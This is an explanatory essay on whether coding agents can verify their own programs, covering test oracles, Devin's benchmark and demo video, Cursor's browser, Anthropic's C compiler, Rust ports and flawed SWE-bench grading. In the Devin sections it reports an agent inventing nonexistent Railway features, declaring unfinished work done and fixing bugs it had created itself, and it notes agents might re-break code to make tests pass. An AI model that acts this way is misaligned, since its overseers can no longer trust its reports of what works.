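# Can language models verify software on their own? Coding agents between demonstration and reliability

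## What would it take to verify that a program is correct?

Coding agents are language models that read, edit, run and test computer programs. A language model on its own only produces text, but with access to files and a command line it can change a program, see what happens and try again. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both work this way. Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide for Claude Code users, describes a set-up in which agents look for new bug reports every hour, fix each bug and review the fixes, with no person involved in real time. To decide whether to rely on the result, people need a way to tell whether a program is correct, a problem much older than language models.

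### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), an engineer at OpenAI, explains the mechanism in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The user types an instruction. The software around the model, called the harness, combines the instruction with a list of available tools and sends the text to the model. The model may respond by requesting a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness then runs the command, adds the output to the text and queries the model again. This can happen hundreds of times before the user gets a reply. The loop ends when the model sends a message with no tool call in it, such as a note that it has added the file the user wanted.

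Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists six likely steps for the instruction "fix the failing tests": run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. Checking is therefore part of the loop, but in the loop's basic form nothing outside the model determines when the work is finished. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude stops when it judges the task complete or needs more context, and the user then checks the work by hand.

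Users can set a goal, such as a score of 90 on Lighthouse (a tool that rates web pages), and a second model then checks whether the agent has met it each time the agent tries to stop. This helps keep the agent from stopping too early, but it does not help much if the goal is a poor measure of correctness, since a shop's page can score 90 and still show the wrong prices.

### Correct according to what?

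A program is correct when its behaviour agrees with a specification, a formal or informal statement of what the program is supposed to do. A small example is enough to show most of the difficulties. Suppose that someone asks an agent for a function that tells whether a year is a leap year, and the agent writes this:

```
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The second line returns "true" if the year is divisible by 4 and "false" otherwise. The agent tries 2023 (false), 2024 (true) and 2000 (true). All three answers are right, and the agent declares the task done.

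The function is wrong for 1900. In the Gregorian calendar, a year that ends a century is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, according to the U.S. Naval Observatory's *Leap Years* page. So 2000 was a leap year, but 1900 was not and 2100 will not be. The test for 2000 does not reveal the error, even though 2000 ends a century, because it is a leap year under both the correct rule and the wrong one.

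The function is wrong for three years in each 400-year cycle and right for the other 397. It is right for every year from 1901 to 2099, so the same two lines would be correct if the specification covered only those years. Correctness is a relation between a program and a specification, so you can't judge it from the program alone.

The specification itself may still be wrong, and software engineers have separate words for checking the program against it and checking the specification itself. In *The difference between verification and validation*, Easterbrook (2010) repeats definitions he drafted for a NASA facility. Verification means asking whether the builders are building the system right, and validation means asking whether they are building the right system. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits the engineer Barry Boehm with posing nearly the same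 questions in 1984.

A program can be correct under one specification and wrong under another, as Excel's treatment of leap years shows. Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year* explains that an earlier spreadsheet, Lotus 1-2-3, treated 1900 as a leap year, and that Excel kept the error so that both programs would number dates the same way. Correcting it now would move almost every date in existing worksheets by one day. Excel is wrong about 1900 if the specification is the calendar, but right if the specification requires compatibility with Lotus. Testing cannot settle which of these specifications people should want.

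Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, write the distinction in symbols, following earlier work by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson. Let R be what people actually require, S the written specification, W the assumptions about the world in which the program will run, and P the program. Two things must hold:

- P ⊨ S: the program satisfies the specification.
- S ∧ W ⊨ R: the specification, together with the assumptions, guarantees what people require.

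Suppose S is "true for every year that divides by 4" and W is "users only enter years from 1901 to 2099". The faulty function satisfies S, and its answers are right as long as W holds. But if somebody enters 1900, the birth year of an ancestor, the function wrongly returns true. W was false, and comparing P with S could not have revealed that. Sion and April therefore leave the judgments about R and W to people and to experience after release. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026), a study of automatic test generation, also concludes that writing a correct specification still needs a human.

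### The oracle problem

A more diligent agent might add a test for 1900. But if it still mistakenly believes that every fourth year is a leap year, it will write the test to expect "true". The function will return "true", and the test will pass.

The suite now covers the year on which the function fails, but it is worse than before. If somebody later corrects the function, this test will fail, and an agent told to make all tests pass may well put the bug back.

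The hard part of testing the function on 1900 was knowing what the answer should be. Whatever supplies that judgment is called a test oracle, and it can be an expected value, a second program or a person. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) defines an oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour, and the oracle problem is the difficulty of getting one. The paper compares real oracles with the "ground truth", an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. A real oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right, so an unsound one produces false accepts. It is complete if it accepts everything that is right, so an incomplete one produces false rejects. The bad test for 1900 is both unsound and incomplete, because it passes wrong code and fails correct code.

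Several substitutes exist for a full specification, and Barr and colleagues sort them by where the information comes from. Some faults, such as crashes, are obvious without any specification, but `is_leap` never crashes on a whole number. One can also compare the function with another program. Excel gives the same wrong answer for 1900, although comparing the two at 2100 would expose the fault. Another method is to check a known relation between outputs. The Gregorian calendar has 97 leap years in every 400, and the faulty function counts 100, so this check catches the bug without anyone knowing the answer for a single year. It only works if the number 97 comes from somewhere other than the agent's misreading, because an agent that believed the simple rule would have expected 100.

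Older evidence suggests that most bad tests written by models have a wrong expected output. *Nexus* (2025) reports an experiment in which GPT-4.1-nano, a small model of that year, wrote tests from plain-language descriptions of programming exercises, and researchers examined the incorrect tests by hand. On HumanEval, a standard set of short Python problems, 89% of the incorrect tests had a wrong expected output and 11% had an invalid input. The other benchmarks showed much the same pattern. These percentages cover only the incorrect tests, so they don't show how often the model gets a test wrong, and the model is far behind those of late 2026. Letting a model read the code before it writes the tests carries a related risk. According to *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026), earlier research found that tests generated from faulty code inherit its faults,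 which cut fault detection from 25% to about 14%.

Sion and April looked for the shared misreading in a more recent model and did not find it. They had Claude Sonnet 5.5 build three small Python services from written specifications, five times each, and write its own tests. All 15 programs passed a hidden set of tests, but the agent's own tests had a gap. One specification required that a payment key, which prevents a customer from paying twice, belong to the user rather than to the login session. The agent implemented this correctly every time but never tested it. When the researchers deliberately changed the code to tie the key to the session, a technique called mutation testing, the agent's tests missed the fault in every run.

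The equivalent here would be an agent that writes the full leap-year rule but tests only 2023, 2024 and 2000. The code is right, but the tests would still pass if a later edit removed the century rule. I don't think the study shows that shared misreadings have gone away, because the services were small and the specifications unusually precise, as Sion and April point out. Vague instructions make them much more likely.

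### What passing tests leave open

Even with a perfect oracle, tests cover only the inputs that somebody tries. Dijkstra (1970) concluded in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". His example was a machine at his university that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. At some tens of microseconds per multiplication, trying all 2⁵⁴ possible pairs would have taken more than 10,000 years.

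Testing `is_leap` on 100 years chosen at random from complete 400-year cycles, and checking each result against the true calendar, still leaves a 47% chance of missing the fault. Larger programs are less likely to be correct. Dijkstra estimated that if each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with a probability of roughly p to the power N. With 100 components at 99% each, that probability is about 37%.

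Wayne describes an exception to the remark in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*. If a function has finitely many possible inputs, testing all of them proves it correct. This is practical for the years 1 to 9999, provided that someone has the correct answer for each year to compare with.

Dijkstra's own way out was to look inside the program. Here is a corrected version:

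```
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

A reader can check the function by cases. If the year is not divisible by 4, the function returns "false", as it should. If the year is divisible by 4 but not by 100, it correctly returns "true". If the year is divisible by 100, it returns "true" only when the year is also divisible by 400, which is the century rule. These cases cover every year, so the argument shows that the function is always correct, which test results alone could not show. A reader could also notice from the code that the answers repeat every 400 years, and then run 400 tests. Those tests are enough only because of what the reader noticed in the code, since a program that looked up 400 stored answers would pass the same tests and might return nonsense for the next year.

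No tool can do this kind of reasoning for every program. Rice (1953) proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

The leap-year function shows why. Suppose a tool could correctly determine, for any program, whether it implements the leap-year rule. Given an arbitrary program A, we could write a new program that runs A, ignores its output, and then applies the rule to the year. The new program implements the rule exactly when A stops, because it never answers if A runs forever. We could therefore learn from the tool's verdict on the new program whether A stops. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the tool cannot exist.

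Rice's theorem applies to agents as it does to any other software, so no agent can judge all programs infallibly. But people rarely need that. Rice added that "there will exist special methods for particular functions", and the argument by cases above is one of them. The theorem also doesn't rule out tools that sometimes answer "don't know", or programming languages restricted enough to make proofs easier. Formal verification, in which a machine checks every step of a proof that a program meets a formal specification, works within these limits. The proof doesn't show that the specification itself is right, so a machine given "true for every year that divides by 4" would correctly certify the faulty function.

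### Finding a bug and certifying that there are none

Finding a bug is therefore very different from certifying that there are none. One reproducible failure, such as the first `is_leap`'s wrong answer for 1900, proves that a program has a bug. Anyone can check that answer against the calendar in seconds, and it doesn't matter who found the failure or how. Passing tests can prove that a program has no bugs only if they are exhaustive or are combined with an argument about the code.

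A failure counts against a program only once somebody has traced it to the program and confirmed the expected answer, which is usually much less work than showing that no failure exists. In Sion and April's study, the software that ran the tests had a defect: it called every test function without arguments, so tests in one common style failed on every program, including the reference solution. Sion and April at first counted 323 tests as invalid, and this defect accounted for 282 of them. Those failures were reproducible, but the programs under test did not cause them.

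The claim that an agent can handle software on its own runs together three claims that need different evidence.

A single correct leap-year function supports the claim that the agent can write correct code, as long as something other than the agent's own report establishes that the function is correct.

Writing a correct function is poor evidence that an agent can know its code is correct. With tests for 2023, 2024 and 2000, the right function and the wrong one give identical results, so the agent has the same grounds for declaring success in both cases. An agent that always declared success would look reliable whenever its code happened to be good. Testing the claim requires giving the agent both correct and incorrect work and counting its false accepts and false rejects.

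*The agent does both every time, unaided.* Showing this requires repeated runs of the same task, including the runs that went badly, and a record of what people did during each run. Suppose the agent writes the faulty function, the user asks "what about 1900?", and the agent fixes it. The final code is correct, but the success was supervised rather than autonomous, because the user knew which year to ask about.

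## What did the best-known demonstrations show?

In March 2024, the start-up Cognition made the best-known early claim that an agent could do a programmer's whole job. It presented Devin, a coding agent with its own command line, code editor and web browser, as the "world's first fully autonomous AI software engineer". *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) supported the claim with a benchmark score and a set of videos. The score has proved much more reliable than the most famous video.

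### Devin's benchmark score

SWE-bench is a collection of 2,294 bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. It grades a change by running the tests that came with the project's own fix. According to Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), the company tested Devin on 570 of these issues, chosen at random, and Devin resolved 79, or 13.86%. The best earlier system had resolved 1.96% when a separate search tool picked the files to edit, and 4.80% when given the right files.

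With 570 issues, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so luck can't explain the gap. Cognition also took sensible precautions. Devin received only the text of the issue, had at most 45 minutes, and got no help during the run. Cognition deleted the later history of each project so that Devin could not copy the real fix, checked the successful runs by hand for signs that Devin had found the fix online, and published Devin's edits.

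Still, Devin failed on six issues out of seven. Gergely pointed this out in *Is the “AI developer” a threat to jobs* within days of the launch, and added that Devin had apparently not written any of Cognition's own website. Some of the failures were near misses. One issue required a new option in every dataset loader of a machine-learning library. Devin added it to several but missed two, an omission that a user without a full list of the loaders could easily overlook.

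In a second, smaller experiment, Cognition let Devin see the tests that would grade its work, and it resolved 23 of 100 issues. Part of the improvement probably came from having a good way to check its work. But the tests also contained information that the issues lacked. One test required an error message with exact wording that no programmer could have guessed.

### The Upwork video

Wu wrote that Cognition had tried giving Devin real jobs from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, and that "it could do those too". In the video, Devin gets a computer-vision model running, fixes errors along the way and compiles a report on the results.

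In April 2024, Carl Brown, a software engineer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, compared the video with the original job.

1. **The client had asked for instructions.** As 80.lv's *“First AI Software Engineer” Creators Are Accused of Lying* recounts, the client wanted to run the models in a public code repository. The deliverable was "detailed instructions" for doing so on a rented Amazon server.
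2. **Devin never saw that part of the request.** Cognition pasted in the first sentence, about wanting to run the models, and told Devin to figure it out.
3. **Devin wrote code that the job did not call for.** Brown argued that the repository's README file already explained how to run the models, and that its instructions still worked with a small change.
4. **Devin had made at least one of the bugs that it fixed.** The error was in a file that did not exist in the client's repository, because Devin had created it during the run.
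5. **It was slow.** Brown did the job himself in 36 minutes, while Devin spent six hours on it, according to ITPro's *The world's 'first AI software engineer' isn't living up to expectations*.

The fourth point is the most relevant to whether agents can check their own work. Any agent that runs its code and reads the errors will fix some of its own mistakes, which is useful. But a viewer who sees an agent find a bug in a stranger's repository will credit it with the harder skill of noticing a fault that somebody else overlooked.

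Tangermann, in *The “First AI Software Engineer” Is Bungling the Vast Majority of Tasks*, quotes Brown calling Devin's work "kind of impressive". But Brown objected to Cognition's statement that viewers could watch Devin get paid for doing work, which he called a lie.

People who defended Devin in online discussions made some fair points. The false statement was in the video's description, not in the footage. A slow agent can still be worth using if it costs much less than an engineer. And promotional videos usually show favourable examples, as 80.lv conceded. None of this answers the first two criticisms, though. Even if Devin had followed its shortened instructions perfectly, the client would still not have received what the job post asked for.

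Cognition had not replied to ITPro's request for comment when the article appeared in early 2025. ITPro did find that the company advises customers to start with small tasks, choose "tasks that you know how to do yourself", and tell Devin how to test its work. This is a much more modest claim than the one at the launch, because the user has to supply the test oracle.

To judge a demonstration like this, it is enough to know who chose the task, what served as the oracle, what people did, and what still failed. Cognition chose the Upwork job, apparently after searching the site for "road damage". The oracle was a person looking at output that the client had not requested. People rewrote the request before Devin saw it, and Devin never produced the instructions, which were all the job called for.

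### A month of ordinary use

Answer.AI, a small research lab, gave Devin tasks that its own staff wanted done. Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025), in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, counted 3 successes, 14 failures and 3 inconclusive results in 20 tasks. Sorted by type, they look like this:

| Type of task | Tasks | Successes | Failures | Inconclusive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Creating a new project | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
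| Research | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Analysing existing code | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Changing existing code | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The two new projects that worked were a program that copied data from Notion, a note-taking service, into a Google spreadsheet, and a tracker for the historical positions of Jupiter and Saturn. The third success was a set of research notes on building a chat bot. Their code was not fully correct, but the user had only wanted the general idea.

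Devin often failed by continuing when it should have stopped. Someone asked it to put several applications into a single deployment on Railway, a hosting service that doesn't support this. Devin spent more than a day trying and made up Railway features that don't exist. On another task, it got stuck parsing web pages from Google Scholar. In a third case, a staff member spent several hours trying to get a feature working with Devin, gave up, and wrote it alone in about 90 minutes.

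Other results only looked finished. Devin built a small example app with a custom colour theme, and the page looked good. But when the user tried to modify the theme, nothing changed, because the page was using the default theme's colours. The oracle here was a glance at the page, which produced a false accept. A single deliberate change exposed the problem, much as mutation testing exposes a weak test.

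Husain and colleagues were more worried about being unable to predict which tasks would work than about the failures themselves. Tasks that resembled the early successes failed. For example, copying data between Notion and Google worked, but connecting a meeting-notes service to another application produced code that the user thought would have been easier to write from scratch than to read.

In the table, Devin succeeded on none of the nine tasks that involved existing code, but three successes are too few to establish a pattern. If the three had fallen at random among the 20 tasks, they would all have missed those nine about 14% of the time. The overall success rate is also uncertain, since 3 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 38%. Several of the tasks used Answer.AI's own, less common programming tools, which probably made them harder for Devin than average.

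Although the trial was small, it is more informative than the Upwork video because the people who chose the tasks needed the results and reported failures as well as successes. The agent's unpredictability also creates more work for users. An agent that reliably handles one kind of task and fails at another can save time on the first kind, but if users can't tell beforehand which kind a task is, they have to check all of the agent's work.

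### Devin and its rivals since then

These results describe a product of 2024 and early 2025, and agents have improved greatly since. Cognition's *Devin's 2025 Performance Review* (2025) still rated Devin "senior-level at codebase understanding but junior at execution", although by that November it had merged hundreds of thousands of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. In May 2026, Cognition's *More Devins in More Places* (2026) reported that Devin accounted for 89% of the code committed by the company's own engineers, and other agents for the rest. According to Cognition (2026), Devin's daily merged pull requests nearly doubled between September and early December 2026, and annualised revenue passed $1.4 billion.

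Companies have also made bigger claims about agents working alone. Cognition's *Meet Devin, your team's autonomous software engineer* advertises an agent that tests its work in its own browser, records the tests, and "won't stop until the PR is ready to merge". *Cognition launches Devin Bots, a persistent software development agent* (Shao, 2026) describes a version that can oversee a project for days or weeks, and names Anthropic's Duet and OpenAI's Dots as competitors.

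The Answer.AI trial, in which Devin succeeded only 3 times out of 20, is a poor estimate of what Devin can do today, because thousands of engineers would be unlikely to keep using an agent that failed so often. But a count of merged pull requests includes only successes, so it can't establish a success rate without the number of failed attempts. Likewise, the 89% figure is based on which program committed the code, so it doesn't measure how often an engineer had to correct Devin first.

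*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), by Cognition's own researchers, set a stricter standard in June 2026. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks and defined what they would accept into their projects. A change scores zero if it fails any requirement that a maintainer would treat as mandatory. The best models of that month performed poorly. Progress was fast, but scores were still far from perfect in November. On a second version of the benchmark, Cognition's latest model scored 41.3, up from 24.1 for its predecessor, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 47.3, in the comparison that accompanies Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026).

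### Cursor's browser

The demonstrations of 2026 were much larger than an Upwork job. In January, Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in agents, set hundreds of agents to work on a web browser. Cursor engineer Wilson Lin reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) that the agents ran for close to a week and wrote more than a million lines of code. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, said that the browser "kind of" worked and displayed simple websites mostly correctly.

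People who downloaded the code had trouble building the browser. A developer who writes as embedding-shapes got dozens of compiler errors, and none of about 100 earlier versions compiled cleanly either. Critics also disputed the claim that the browser was built "from scratch", because it used existing libraries to read HTML and CSS, the languages web pages are written in.

Cursor then repaired the code and added instructions. The programmer Simon Willison built the browser and opened several sites with it. The pages were readable and mostly looked right, with some obvious glitches. So the agents had produced a browser that could display websites, but the first version the public could inspect did not build, which is one of the easiest things to check.

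Lin said this was partly deliberate. If every agent must leave the code free of errors before it saves a change, hundreds of agents spend their time waiting for each other and fixing the same small mistakes. Cursor let some errors through, expecting another agent to fix them soon. This is a reasonable way to organise the work, but somebody then has to produce a clean version before making claims about the result.

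Cursor chose the task, which was hard to fake because people know what a browser should do. The agents could read the official web standards and look at screenshots of their pages. But a written standard still has to be turned into tests, and a screenshot that looks about right can hide many faults. People designed the system of agents and, after the complaints, helped make the result usable. It still lacked most of the features that separate a rough page viewer from a browser someone could use every day.

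### Anthropic's C compiler

A month later Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, published a project with a much better oracle. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. The work took about two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The compiler had about 100,000 lines of code and could compile the Linux operating-system kernel for three kinds of processor.

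C compilers are unusually easy to test. Programmers have spent decades collecting small C programs with known results, including a "torture test" suite for GCC, the standard free compiler. Carlini's agents could run these suites after every change, and the finished compiler passed about 99% of the tests in most of them. A compiler can also be tested on large real programs, such as databases and the game Doom, where failures are obvious.

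GCC itself was even more useful. When the agents reached the Linux kernel, they all ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's work. The kernel is one huge program, so when it failed, it was hard to tell which of its thousands of files the new compiler had translated wrongly. Carlini wrote a test that compiled most of the files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in that selection. If it broke, the test could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again, until only a few possible culprits remained. Different agents could then work on different bugs.

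This method requires a second compiler that already works correctly, so it can't be used for a new kind of program that has no existing equivalent.

Carlini chose the task partly to find the limits of the model. He wrote none of the compiler's code, but he did a lot of work to test it. He found test suites, wrote checks, watched for recurring mistakes and added tests to prevent them. He warned that the checker has to be nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he built a stricter system that ran the tests on every change.

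Carlini's list of remaining failures is also longer and more specific than in most demonstrations. The compiler relied on GCC for the small piece of 16-bit code that starts Linux on ordinary PCs. Its own assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy, so the demonstration used GCC's. The compiled programs ran more slowly than those GCC produced with all its optimisations switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but could not.

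Soon after the release, a user reported that the compiler could not compile "hello world", the short program that beginners write first, because it failed to find a standard file on that user's computer. It could build an operating system on Carlini's machine because the files there were where it looked for them. The compiler depended on an assumption about the world (W in Sion and April's notation) that the tests never varied and that was false on the user's computer.

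### Two rewrites in Rust

In the largest demonstrations of 2026, coding agents translated existing programs into another programming language. Jarred Sumner described one of these in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). He created Bun, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser and consisted of about 535,000 lines of the Zig language. Claude ported it to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

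The task was Sumner's own project, Bun, which Anthropic had bought in December 2025, so this demonstration also came from the company that sells the agent. But Bun was an existing product, not a small example chosen for convenience, and its users would notice if it stopped working.

A port has an oracle that most projects lack, because the old program shows what the new one should do. Bun's tests are written mainly in JavaScript and TypeScript, the languages that Bun runs, so they apply to the Rust version without translation. The Rust compiler adds a partial check by rejecting many kinds of memory error before the program runs.

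GitHub's rewrite was slower and larger. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) describes how GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent in Rust, producing more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months. One engineer led most of the work with a team's support, and estimated that the AI cost about $120,000. The engineer thought the rewrite would once have taken a whole team a year or two. The time estimate is plausible, but nobody tested it.

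GitHub chose software that it depends on, and the existing version could again serve as a reference for what the new one should do. The human contribution is harder to judge than for the C compiler, because "one engineer" could mean someone who answered two questions a day or someone who spent all day rejecting bad designs. These would support very different claims about autonomy.

A port can be finished quickly and still be incorrect, since days and lines of code measure only speed and size. To judge correctness, one would want a count of regressions (things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one) over several months of real use. Comparing the two versions would also miss any bug they share, like the 1900 leap-year error in Lotus and Excel.

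The quality of the oracle explains a good deal of the difference between these projects. The C compiler could be checked against test suites and GCC, and both rewrites had a working program to imitate. Cursor's agents had standards and pictures to work from, and their browser was rougher. The specification for Devin's Upwork job omitted the important part. The models, budgets and tasks also differed, and the later rewrites used much stronger models than the browser did, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the oracle. But it agrees with Carlini's account, in which most of the human effort went into making sure the agents could check whether their code was correct.

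### One success out of how many attempts?

A demonstration can prove that something is possible. One model-written compiler that builds Linux proves that language models can write such a compiler, just as one wrong answer for 1900 proves that `is_leap` has a bug. This is true even though Anthropic chose the task and the compiler is slow.

A single success is very weak evidence of how often an agent succeeds. Answer.AI found that Devin completed 15% of its tasks. If a company let an agent with that success rate try 20 independent tasks, it would have a 96% chance of getting at least one success to film. A viewer could not tell that film from one of an agent that completes 90% of its tasks.

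Many teams try ambitious projects, and those whose projects work are more likely to write about them. This selection happens between companies because a single company is unlikely to repeat a project as large as the Bun port 20 times and publish the best attempt. Carlini partly addressed the problem by describing earlier attempts. The first Claude Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any big real program, and Opus 4.6 then produced one that could compile Linux. Those attempts show how quickly the models improved, but estimating how reliably Opus 4.6 can produce such a compiler would take several fresh runs with the same model, tests and amount of help.

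## Does passing a benchmark mean the agent did the task?

A benchmark counts failures as well as successes, unlike a demonstration. Its designers choose the tasks in advance, the agent attempts all of them, and a program grades the results, so the score depends heavily on how well that program grades. In 2024 and 2025 the standard benchmark for coding agents was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected from SWE-bench, the collection Cognition used to test Devin. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it no longer reported scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but it withdrew that recommendation five months later.

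### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Each SWE-bench task is based on a human programmer's fix to one of 12 projects. A maintainer (someone responsible for the project) merged the fix together with new or changed tests. The agent receives the code from before the fix and the original report of the problem. It has to write a patch, a set of edits that should solve the problem.

As *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes, the grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the human fix is in place, so they check that the problem is gone. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix, so they catch patches that break something else. The agent doesn't see these tests, and its patch must pass all of them.

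Suppose a user reports that `is_leap` wrongly returns "true" for 1900. The fail-to-pass test checks that 1900 now gives "false", and the pass-to-pass tests check that 2023 and 2024 still work. A patch that returns "false" for every year ending a century would pass all three tests, although it now gives the wrong answer for 2000. The tests can also reject a correct patch. If the human programmer put the century rule in a helper function called `is_century`, and the new tests call that helper by name, a correct patch without it will fail.

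OpenAI tried to remove such problems in 2024. It had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, three engineers per task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Most of these are small repairs. The reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer who knew the code would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of them, and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. Nearly half of the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django. So even with perfect grading, a high score would mainly show that an agent can make small, clearly described fixes in well-known Python code.

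### Tests that reject correct work

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models, OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and they found material flaws in the tests or description of at least 59.4% of the tasks.

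The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. One of these tasks involves pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's structure. A user asked for the diagrams to show type hints, which are notes in the code stating, for example, that a value should be text. The human fix added a function named `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name even though the user's report never mentions it. An agent can make the diagrams show type hints as requested and still fail, because the test file stops with an import error before it checks any diagrams.

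In another 18.8% of the audited tasks, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. For example, a fix in the mathematics library SymPy dealt with three separate reports, but the benchmark gives the agent only one. Models often fixed the problem they were given and then failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% figure covers only the tasks OpenAI picked, on which a strong model had trouble. It corresponds to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. That is well above the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain had estimated eight months earlier, after checking 40 of the tasks that none of five leading systems could solve. If all 82 tasks were impossible, no agent could score above 83.6% without cheating, and a model at 80.9% would have almost no room left to improve.

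OpenAI's decision to sample tasks that o3 failed also limited what the engineers could find. Tests that are too weak accept wrong patches, so tasks with such tests would rarely appear in the sample. The audit therefore provides good evidence of false rejects but very little about false accepts.

### SWE-Bench Pro had similar problems

SWE-Bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks than SWE-bench Verified, but they were also collected automatically from the histories of existing projects. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken.

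This time OpenAI used agents to help with the audit. An automated filter first read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Agents based on Codex then investigated each of these in its original codebase, where they could run the tests and look for conventions that might resolve an ambiguity. A researcher made the final decision and judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and this group judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI sorted the flaws into four kinds:

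- Overly strict tests enforce details of the implementation that the instructions don't mention.
- Underspecified prompts omit requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that an agent could not reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass.
- Misleading prompts point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

Low-coverage tests cause false accepts, while the other flaws mostly cause false rejects. People and agents also disagreed most about low coverage. The engineers considered it the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agent-assisted review did so in 4.1%. The engineers were stricter in general, but this difference may also mean that agents are worse at noticing what a test fails to check.

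By OpenAI's numbers, the best model passed many broken tasks. Its score of 80.3% is about 587 of 731 tasks, but the agent-assisted review judged 200 tasks broken, leaving only 531. So at least 56 of the passes were on broken tasks, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Some of these were probably incomplete fixes that weak tests let through. To pass an overly strict test, though, a model has to match a detail it wasn't given, by luck, by a good guess about the project's conventions, or from memory.

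Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, objects that OpenAI published the totals of both audits but not its verdict on each task, so nobody outside the company can recalculate the scores without the broken tasks. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish an audit trail showing what reviewers removed, which hidden requirements the tests contain, how the designers checked for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset. The request seems modest for these benchmarks, since the tasks were already public and OpenAI already had the verdicts.

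### What the errors do to a score

Suppose an agent writes 100 patches and 60 of them are right. The grader rejects 20% of the right patches, so 48 pass. It also accepts 15% of the 40 wrong ones, so another 6 pass. The agent scores 54%, but 6 of the 54 passing patches (one in nine) are wrong, and 12 of the 46 failing patches are right.

In general, if c is the share of patches that are right, r the share of right patches that the grader rejects, and a the share of wrong patches that it accepts, then

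score = c(1 − r) + (1 − c)a

The two errors push the score in opposite directions, so the score can be accurate even when the grader makes mistakes. If r were 10% instead of 20%, the agent would score exactly 60%, its true rate, but one in ten of the passing patches would still be wrong. That might not matter to someone ranking agents, but it should matter to someone about to merge a particular patch.

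How far to trust a pass also depends on the agent. The same grader, with r at 20% and a at 15%, gives these results for three agents:

| Patches that are right | Score | Passing patches that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 28% | 43% |
| 60% | 54% | 11% |
| 90% | 73.5% | 2% |

The grader also makes agents look more alike than they are. An agent that is always wrong scores 15% and one that is always right scores 80%, so a true difference of 10 percentage points shrinks to 6.5.

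These error rates are only an illustration, but Datacurve, a company with its own benchmark, tried to measure the real ones for SWE-Bench Pro, and VentureBeat reported the results in May 2026. Datacurve ran ten model configurations three times each on 30 randomly chosen tasks and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. Going by the model's judgments, the benchmark's tests accepted 8.5% of wrong patches and rejected 24% of right ones. At those rates, an agent with 60% of its patches right would score 49%, and about one in 14 of its passing patches would be wrong.

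Datacurve had an interest in finding fault with a competitor, and its judge can make mistakes too. The false-reject rate also doesn't fit the best reported score. If the tests reject 24% of correct patches, an agent that solves every task correctly should score 76%, but the top model reached 80.3%. With only 30 tasks, chance could explain the difference. The strongest models may also match the tests' hidden requirements more often than the average model.

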